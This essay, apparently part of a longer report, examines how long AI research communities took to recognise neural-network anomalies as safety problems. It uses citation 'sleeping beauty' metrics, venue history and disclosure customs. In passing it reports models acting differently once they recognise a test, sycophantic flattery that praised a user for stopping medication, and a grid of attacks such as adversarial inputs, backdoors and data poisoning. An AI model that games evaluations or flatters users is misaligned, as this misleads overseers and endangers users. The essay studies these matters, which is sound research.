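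The two findings were also at different stages. Altered images that fool a network are the whole anomaly, while the random directions were only a hint of polysemantic neurons. Counting from the first sighting of such a neuron, in February 2016, the lag is 79 months, still more than twice the 30 months for altered images. The remaining gap reflects a difference between the anomalies themselves, and possibly in who was ready to receive them. A mislabelled photograph is plainly an error, and security researchers already had a vocabulary for attackers. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars makes no visible error, and it needed a longer argument. One pair of cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

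### Premature discoveries

Scientists have puzzled over similar delays in other fields. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent asked whether it is meaningful to call a discovery ahead of its time. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 evidence that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists knew about it and discussed it, but did little with it for eight years. When 20 eminent geneticists surveyed their field in 1950, only one gave Avery's result more than a passing mention.

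Stent attributed the delay to geneticists' beliefs about DNA. They thought it was a monotonous molecule like starch, the same in every organism, and so could hardly carry hereditary information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that its composition differs between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published new evidence in 1952 that DNA is the hereditary material, it had an immediate effect. Stent concluded that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He preferred this to the popular explanation that Avery was too modest to advertise his work.

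His criterion fits the matched pair rather well. The argument that altered images are a safety problem is short. Someone alters an input on purpose, and the system makes a mistake that benefits them. Security researchers accepted every step. The argument about polysemantic neurons is longer because it depends on a plan to check AI systems for deception by looking inside them. Few people, if any, had such a plan in 2016, so there was no accepted idea on which to base the argument.

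Glitch tokens fit this explanation poorly. Recognizing a chatbot that insults its users as a reliability problem takes one step of reasoning, yet 14 months passed before anyone published the connection. The harm may have been too small for anyone to bother sooner.

There is also a risk of circularity, because the steps of an argument look simple once somebody has written them down. Stent denied that prematurity could be judged only in hindsight, and in 1972 he gave examples of claims he considered premature at the time. One was that an animal could acquire another's memories by being injected with extracts of its tissues. He admitted that the experiments were hard to repeat and might be wrong. So his criterion can explain why people ignore a claim, but it can't show whether they are right to ignore it.

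### Sleeping beauties and how to measure them

Others have tried to measure delayed recognition by counting citations. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) gave long-ignored papers their usual name, "sleeping beauties". It describes them by how long they were ignored, how few citations they received in that time, and how many they received in the four years that followed. Of about a million papers from 1988, 41 averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years and then received 21 to 30 in the next four. Only seven others that were cited as rarely over ten years then received more than 30.

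These results depend on where one sets the limits. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a "beauty coefficient" that needs no limits on sleep or awakening. Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak:

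ℓ_t = c₀ + t · (c_m − c₀)/m

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year, and divides each shortfall by that year's citations (or by 1, if there were none):

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed over t = 0 to m

Here is an invented paper that peaks at 20 citations in its fifth year:

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
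| Citations that year | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Straight line to the peak | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Shortfall divided by citations | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The last row adds up to B = 19. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0, and one that gained most of its citations early would score below 0. Ke's team dates the awakening to the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line, which here is the fourth. Real sleepers can score far higher. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete has a score of 2,258 and woke in 1994.

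Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million papers and found no gap between the scores of sleeping beauties and those of ordinary papers. In their view, delayed recognition is a matter of degree, which contradicts Glänzel and Garfield's 2004 argument that it is extremely rare. But *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of the coefficient still have to make an arbitrary choice about how high a score counts as delayed recognition.

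This kind of analysis seems to have been applied to machine learning only indirectly. *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) examined 178,383 computer science papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011. It looked for papers that stayed below a fifth of their peak citation rate for ten years, and used a variant of Ke's method only to date the awakenings. It found 5,086 sleeping beauties, about 5% of them in machine learning and pattern recognition. Two other definitions, applied to the same papers, gave 38,570 and 169,209, and the larger number is 95% of the whole collection.

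*Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm* (Hu, Chen and Cui, 2023) compared the citation curves of highly cited AI papers from 1990 to 2010 with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion. It reported 52 sleeping beauties, or 262 by a looser standard. These are the 1% and 5% of the 5,245 papers whose curves were closest to Einstein's, so the method would have returned the same numbers even if none of the papers were sleeping beauties. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) used the beauty coefficient instead, but on statistics papers. One sleeping beauty it identified was the 1996 paper on the lasso, a way of choosing a few useful variables among many that is now standard in machine learning.

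No published study appears to have computed B for the papers that first reported neural network anomalies, and doing so would be of limited use. A paper has only one citation curve, so the two findings from 2013 would get the same score even though their lags differ by more than six years. Redwood's notes on GPT-2's embeddings and the LessWrong post on glitch tokens aren't conventional papers. Citations also measure attention rather than recognition of a danger.

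### What the list of cases leaves out

A lag can be measured only after it has ended. If nobody has yet argued that an anomaly is dangerous, we know only that its lag is at least as long as the time since somebody first saw it. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and leaving such cases out makes lags look too short. Suppose ten anomalies appeared in 2023, and five take one year to recognize while the other five take six. A table drawn up in 2026 would include only the first five, so its average lag would be one year instead of the true three and a half.

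Somebody who compiled the table above at the end of 2021 would have found no published alignment argument about polysemantic neurons. They would probably have left those neurons out, and a lag of thirty months would then have looked long.

Attention sinks may be a case of the same kind today. When a language model processes a token, it divides its "attention" among the tokens so far, in shares that must add up to one. In September 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that models often give a large share to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, apparently because unneeded attention has to go somewhere. Researchers have mostly discussed this in terms of efficiency, since keeping those tokens in memory helps a model work through very long texts. Three years later, they haven't settled whether it is a safety problem, and the same is true of the goblins after about eleven months.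 Either may turn out to be harmless, in which case there is no lag to measure, but nobody can tell while the question is still open.

Most oddities probably do stay harmless, if neglected papers are any guide. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a later study by van Raan, counted 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited in their first five years. Only 52 averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years. With looser limits, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no early citations will wake at about one in a thousand. Anomalies that researchers write up are surely more likely to matter later than uncited physics papers, but nobody has counted how many stayed harmless.

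Hindsight also distorts the dates. Redwood's 2021 notes on GPT-2 look like a discovery of glitch tokens because we now know what to look for. People search for forerunners of a famous anomaly, which tends to move its start date back and lengthen the lag. People who look hard for the first safety argument will often find an older one, such as Bostrom's 2014 warning, and this shortens the lag. I see no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

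Even attempts to predict sleeping beauties depend on hindsight. Dey and colleagues trained a classifier to identify them soon after publication. About 73% of the papers it picked were sleeping beauties, and it found 45% of those in the collection. But the collection contained only papers that eventually reached 20 citations, which nobody could have known at publication.

The cases are not independent. Carlini worked on both memorized secrets and adversarial examples, Olah on both halves of the matched pair, and Goodfellow on most of the early papers about altered images. A few people with unusual interests could have produced much of the pattern. With only eight cases, changing one case can also reverse a conclusion.

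### Is recognition getting faster?

Lags seem to be getting shorter, but this is partly because recent anomalies have had less time to develop long ones. An anomaly first seen in 2024 can't yet have a lag of more than two years and a few months. The anomalies with long lags date from 2013 to 2017, while emergent misalignment in 2025 had almost none. Lags of zero also occurred earlier, for memorized secrets in 2018 and spam filters in 2004.

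AI research in general has also sped up. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that knowledge now spreads markedly faster in all five subfields it compared. The age of the works that papers cite gives a rough idea of the size of the change. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that the median age of works cited by machine-learning papers fell from 7 years in 2013 to 4 in 2022. For papers on natural language processing it fell from 7.5 years to 3, while in data structures and algorithms, a part of computer science outside AI, it hardly changed.

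Suppose that recognition should simply keep pace with the field. The security lag for adversarial images, 12 to 23 months in the field of 2013, would then correspond to about 7 to 13 months in that of 2022:

12 × 4/7 ≈ 7 and 23 × 4/7 ≈ 13

Glitch tokens took 14 to 28 months to reach a reliability framing. Measured against citation age, recognition got slower, but I wouldn't put much weight on that either. Citation age is a crude measure of a field's pace, partly because it depends on how fast the literature grows. If the number of papers doubles every three years, half of them are less than three years old, and researchers will cite newer work even if nobody reads or thinks any faster. Still, a modest correction for the field's pace can easily reverse the apparent trend.

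Growth in the field could also shorten the lags, even if nobody became better at spotting danger. More people now study neural networks, and some of them study only safety. Van Raan adjusted his counts for a similar reason. His database included about 657,000 papers from 1980 and more than a million from 2000, and a larger literature offers more chances for somebody to rediscover an old result.

Deployment has changed over the same period. Szegedy's team attacked research classifiers, while the sycophantic version of ChatGPT was a product in everyday use, and people recognize a fault more easily in a product they use. Separating these effects would require similar kinds of anomalies from both periods, some in products and some only in laboratories. The eight cases don't include such a set.

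### Did the delays do harm?

There is little documented evidence that the long lags caused harm. No attack that used invisible changes against a deployed image classifier appears to be on record from the months between the discovery and Papernot's threat model in November 2015. Successful attackers don't publish, so the absence of reports doesn't prove there were no attacks. Still, the clearer harm from that delay was the duplicated work that Biggio and Roli complained about.

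Polysemantic neurons had the longest lag, but it is hard to identify anyone harmed by it. If someone had argued earlier that these neurons were a safety problem, researchers might have started looking sooner for ways to separate their meanings. That search has had mixed results, though, so a few extra years might have changed little. The documented harms from glitch tokens are insults and wrong answers.

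Evaluation awareness is more troubling because, between March 2024 and March 2025, evaluators may have drawn conclusions from tests that models had recognized as tests. If so, their confidence in those conclusions was undeserved, and nobody would know without repeating the evaluations.

The better-documented harms happened after the problems had been recognized. Carlini and others extracted a real person's contact details from GPT-2 almost three years after the first warning about memorized secrets, and ChatGPT's flattery reached the public years after researchers had measured sycophancy. In both cases the warning came soon after the observation or before it, and the trouble came from the longer delay in acting on the warning.

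Ignoring strange findings can also be sensible. Stent quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose correct theory of how gases stick to solids was rejected for decades. Polanyi thought the rejection was unavoidable, because scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong. According to the publisher's description of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book, Stent himself thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims.

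Anyone who reread every physics paper that went uncited for five years would have had to read about 19,000 for each one that then began to be cited often (989,205 ÷ 52). Odd behaviour in a neural network usually takes much less work to check, as the searches for glitch tokens and goblins showed.

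## Which communities and venues sped recognition up or slowed it down?

Three groups recognized known anomalies as safety problems: the people who discovered them, researchers from neighbouring fields, and the companies that had built the models, usually after complaints. Their habits of thought seem to have mattered more than where they published.

| Who made the safety argument | Anomalies | Usual lag |
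|---|---|---|
| The discoverers | evasion of spam and malware filters, memorized secrets, emergent misalignment | about zero |
| Neighbours | adversarial images, glitch tokens, evaluation awareness | about 12 to 30 months |
| The developer, after complaints | ChatGPT's flattery | problem already known; days to undo the update |

Polysemantic neurons are hard to classify because the answer depends on which neuron counts as the discovery. Olah's group published the cat-and-car neuron and helped write the safety argument about it almost five years later, so by that starting point the discoverers reframed their own finding as a safety problem, but slowly. If the diver-and-turtle neuron counts as the discovery, neighbouring researchers reframed it. The table leaves out the goblins, whose status is unsettled.

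The table is biased in favour of discoverers. They are credited with a lag of zero when they explain the danger in their first paper. When they don't, a neighbouring community usually recognizes it later, so the lag credited to that community is always above zero. The table therefore shows that recognition takes a long time when discoverers miss the danger, but not that discoverers are better at seeing it.

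Researchers from neighbouring fields often had help from machine learning insiders, as Papernot's group had from Goodfellow. Outsiders who bring a new vocabulary still need to know which results are solid, and insiders can tell them.

Developers have the training data and conversation records, so they can find causes that outsiders can only guess at. They also decide how much to publish, and they have many other faults to fix. User complaints give them a reason to investigate a fault but little information about why it matters.

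### Security researchers brought the attacker with them

Security researchers had a ready way to sort new oddities. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and arrange attacks in a grid:

| What the attacker can change | Cause errors while the system otherwise works | Disrupt the system for everyone | Extract private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to a finished model | adversarial examples | "sponge" inputs that waste computing power | stealing the model, or finding out whose records trained it |
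| Training data | backdoors, which make the model fail on a chosen signal | poisoning that ruins accuracy generally | poisoning that makes later leaks easier |

Researchers can place an altered photograph in the top left cell of the grid as soon as they see it, and a recited social security number in the top right. The cat-and-car neuron and a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test have no place in the grid, because neither involves an attacker. The grid therefore speeds up the recognition of anomalies as security problems but not as alignment problems. Biggio ended his 2025 keynote with a related question about how to deal with threats that nobody can foresee.

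Much of the early work appeared outside security conferences, which weakens the case for crediting them with the quick recognition. Dalvi's and Lowd's papers on spam came out at a data-mining conference. Biggio and his co-authors presented their poisoning attack at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2012, and their evasion attack at a European machine-learning conference in 2013. Most deep-learning researchers seem to have missed these papers, even though they appeared at conferences in their own field. In 2022 ICML gave the poisoning paper its Test of Time award, which honours work from ten years earlier.

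Researchers brought the idea of an attacker with them, and sharing a venue did not lead two communities to read each other's work. Security conferences mattered more at the next stage, because their audiences expected a realistic attacker. Papernot's threat model, his group's attack on a hosted network, and Sharif's attack using eyeglass frames all appeared at them.

Security researchers also kept asking whether attacks worked on commercial products. In 2021 Luca Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues hid pieces of harmless programs inside malicious Windows files, using a search that needed no access to a detector's inner workings. To their surprise, some commercial antivirus products missed the altered files too. Results like this make it hard to dismiss an attack as academic, which is how Biggio says adversarial attacks looked at first.

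### Machine-learning conferences in the 2010s

Machine-learning researchers judged a method mainly by its accuracy on held-out data, so Szegedy's team and Goodfellow both stressed that training on adversarial images improved accuracy on ordinary ones. This made a strange result respectable in the field, but judging methods by accuracy gave researchers no reason to describe an attacker.

The alignment framing had a harder time gaining acceptance. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, began speaking publicly about losing control of AI in 2013, some machine-learning researchers dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One researcher who started a doctorate around that time later recalled telling strangers at conferences about working to stop AI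 from killing everyone. By then few of them were hostile, but they usually said this was cool and described their own work on image recognition or some other topic, without asking more.

This is one person's memory, and it concerns talk of human extinction, which is very different from a paper on misread photographs. But it suggests why an alignment argument about a particular anomaly might have attracted little interest. The reception improved somewhat in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described accidents in terms that machine-learning researchers already used, and in the same period a top machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

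Some people blame slow recognition on a habit of trying fixes until something seems to work and then moving on. In an online debate, one participant gave the example of a popular type of image generator that researchers kept using even though it was known to leave out whole kinds of picture, a problem they never fully solved. Another answered that someone who wants attractive pictures may not care about the missing ones, and that researchers would take a problem seriously once it was both very bad and clearly real.

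The reply is a sensible account of how people set priorities, but it also implies long lags. Polysemantic neurons, for example, were clearly real by 2017, but hardly anyone yet had a reason to think they were bad.

### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah's group needed to publish dozens of pictures of what neurons respond to, often with interactive diagrams, and ordinary papers are poorly suited to this. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* both appeared in Distill, an online journal founded for such work. Distill's editors (2018) described the journal's main service as making unusual research formats legitimate, which they thought required a few excellent articles.

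The editors had given up this theory by July 2021, when they suspended the journal. According to the notice, Distill (2021), open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by the journal's name. The main constraint was the workload of the volunteer editors, who had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles. Several had burned out. They were also expected to mentor authors whose articles they might then have to reject.

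Few people had both the skills and the interest to write Distill articles, and many of those who did were editors, so critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff. In response, it held back several articles by its editors that it considered valuable. Olah and Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, helped write Distill's hiatus notice. The notice does not name the withheld articles, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were about polysemantic neurons.

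Distill's editors were tired and explaining a decision they had already made, so their judgement that the venue mattered little should be treated with some caution. The dates support it, however. Distill published the clearest early example of a polysemantic neuron and later the name for it, but neither article made a safety argument, and that argument came more than a year after the journal stopped publishing.

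By then the group was publishing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that describes its research as building heavily on a series of Distill articles. The first paper appeared there in December 2021, five months after the notice, and the safety argument about superposition followed in 2022. The site also carries short reports of unfinished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said some were too minor ever to become a paper.

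Informal notes of this kind can make an observation traceable sooner. By contrast, Redwood's notes on GPT-2 sat unpublished for months after someone had described the strange embeddings. The drawback of informal publication is that no outside editor decides what appears. Distill had provided both outside editors and a neutral venue. Its editors warned that people would see an article on one organization's blog as that organization's work, and that others might then be less willing to collaborate. They thought a separate website for each article would solve this, but the Transformer Circuits Thread is a site where a team at one company publishes its work.

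### Forum votes and academic citations

Rumbelow and Watkins published their discovery of glitch tokens on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who worry about AI, and on its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum. Nobody had to review the post first, and OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT within days.

The post has 206 comments and 683 points from readers' votes, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page. The training programme where Rumbelow and Watkins did the work credits it with 18 citations, without explaining how it counted them. Votes and citations can't be compared directly, but 18 is few for a post that started a line of research. Dey and colleagues' study of sleeping beauties in computer science included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it would have left out a paper cited as often as this post.

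The forum's attention was also uneven. Watkins wrote or co-wrote ten of the 15 posts on the page. The first post received about 38% of the points and 43% of the comments. Most of the others followed up on particular strings or looked further into how models represent words.

The forum discussion produced no clear argument about harm, and academic papers made that argument only more than a year later. A forum can shorten the time to publication from months to hours, but its readers will discuss what fascinates them, whether or not it bears on harm. The academic papers did eventually appear, which shows that the forum and the journals were linked, though weakly.

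Alignment researchers rely on the Alignment Forum more than most fields rely on one website. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 preprints, and used software to group them by topic without predefined topics. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work as preprints. In a survey that year, about half of the respondents called the forum their main place for sharing research.

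A security or image-recognition researcher who read only papers would therefore have missed much of the theory that explained why anomalies mattered for alignment. The study counted where texts appeared, not who cited whom, so it shows that the two groups could have missed each other's work but not how often they did.

### How separate are the communities?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) directly measures the distance between two neighbouring groups. One studies AI safety, meaning how to keep capable systems under control, and the other studies AI ethics, which covers matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 6,442 that matched a list of keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They classified each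 author by the keywords in that author's papers, then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Seen from one side, 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with their own kind. These figures leave out a large group. More than half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields and counted as "mixed", and the three percentages fit together exactly if nobody in that group is included. For every 100 collaborations between safety authors, 73.5% implies about 36 with ethics authors, and 68.2% then implies about 77 within ethics:

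(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83%

The specialists are divided, since random pairing of the two groups would give about 50%. But half of the regular authors work on both sides, so the field is less divided than the headline suggests.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who write papers with a great many others, as happens in any co-authorship network. There is better evidence of a gap between the two groups in the share of pairs that were connected. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with random labels.

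Most AI ethics and AI safety papers engage little with the other field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to read 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. It also scored how seriously each paper engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. On these scores, 95.4% of papers were "disengaged", and only 59 did what the researchers call "critical bridging".

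The researchers checked the scores by hand for all the papers in the rare categories and for 100 others. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where convinced. This procedure would raise agreement even if the model's reasons were persuasive but wrong. The "disengaged" category also covers any specialist paper that mentions the other field in passing or not at all, which is how most papers treat most neighbouring fields.

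Robustness against attack was a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would have covered it, but none did. The two fields engage with each other about whose values a system should follow, and almost never about the technical failures that most of the anomalies began with.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 involved both, because a model that praises a user for stopping their medication is most dangerous to someone who trusts it. Safety researchers had tests for flattery and ethics researchers had studied dependence, so a company that consulted only one field would have missed part of the problem.

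The clearest delay came from the separation between security researchers and deep-learning researchers around 2013, which neither study covers. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, the main channels for work on glitch tokens and evaluation awareness.

### Could someone search for missed warnings?

*Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, argues that safety researchers learned of relevant findings in ordinary AI research through an informal process that nobody had designed to be quick. It proposes searching ordinary AI papers systematically for such findings. Its historical example is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. The post also lists adversarial examples and the visualization of neurons.

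The post estimates that perhaps 400 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI, against 22,822 English-language AI publications and patents in 2021. That is about one a week for each person, but keeping up would have been harder than that suggests because some of the 400 worked on policy and everyone had other work to do. The post puts output from 2010 to 2020 at more than a million papers, including Chinese-language ones, which makes a backlog of over 2,500 per person.

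The post considers hiring experts, inviting tips from the public and training a language model to flag promising papers. There would be too few experts, and the tips might be mostly bad. The language model would learn from safety researchers' verdicts on its suggestions, and the post points out that the model might learn to withhold whole classes of insight that those researchers didn't appreciate.

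In 2016, a reviewer shown the diver-and-turtle neuron would probably have marked it as irrelevant, because the safety argument did not exist yet. A model trained on that verdict would have skipped the cat-and-car neuron a year later. Searching with such a model would work best for anomalies like altered photographs, where the idea of the danger was already common but two communities had failed to talk to each other. It would be much less useful where nobody had thought of the danger.

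### Telling the company that made the model

Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial model can publish it, tell the developer, or do both in turn. Software security has long-established customs for disclosing flaws, and Carlini and his collaborators brought them to AI. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing their findings on text that ChatGPT had memorized, and Land and Bartolo told Google about Gemma's glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins simply posted the glitch tokens they found.

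Giving developers advance notice protects users when a flaw is easy to exploit, but it delays the public record, by three months in the first case. For a harmless oddity, the delay has no benefit. Disclosure customs also assume that anyone can reproduce the flaw by following instructions. That holds for glitch tokens but not for flattery, because one fawning answer proves little and the fault shows up only across many conversations, most of which only the developer can see.

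In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting these customs to general-purpose AI. They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security holes and protect researchers acting in good faith from legal action, and a way to send a report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Sharing reports this way would have suited glitch tokens, which turned up in several companies' models.

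The events of 2026 suggest that reporting was still improvised, even between large organizations. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion to an inbox for tips from the public. If a company with lawyers and a security team had no better address, a student who notices something strange in a chatbot is unlikely to have one. A reporting form also helps only people who already think they have found a flaw, and nobody would have filed a serious report about goblins in November 2025.

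### Can people be too quick to say "safety"?

Researchers can also call something a safety problem when it isn't one, and they have reasons to do so if conferences, funders and employers reward the label, so faster recognition is not always better. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the name "safetywashing" for the related practice of presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Across many models, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked a measure of general ability. A developer could then improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. Roytburg and Miller report the same complaint about research that treats benchmark scores as a stand-in for the values a system ought to respect.

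Some of the quick recognition since 2018 could be due to fashion. Someone who finds an odd behaviour in a language model today can call it a curiosity or a risk, and calling it a risk will probably attract more readers. A referee who doubted the practical importance of emergent misalignment raised a version of this worry.

If scores on a safety benchmark closely match general ability, the benchmark is a poor measure of safety work. The danger can still be real, since a model that gives fewer wrong medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. Ren's group wanted safety research to pursue goals that can be separated from general ability, which suggests a test for anomalies. Those that persist or grow as models improve need special attention, while those that shrink may not.

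Several of the anomalies persisted as models became more capable. Sycophancy, evaluation awareness and emergent misalignment were all stronger in larger or newer models, and KataGo had exploitable weaknesses despite its superhuman play. People who called these safety problems early were therefore not relabelling ordinary progress. Whether a problem persists as models improve is harder to judge for glitch tokens, because they depend on how a developer prepared the vocabulary and the training text, and a very capable model can have them if nobody checked.
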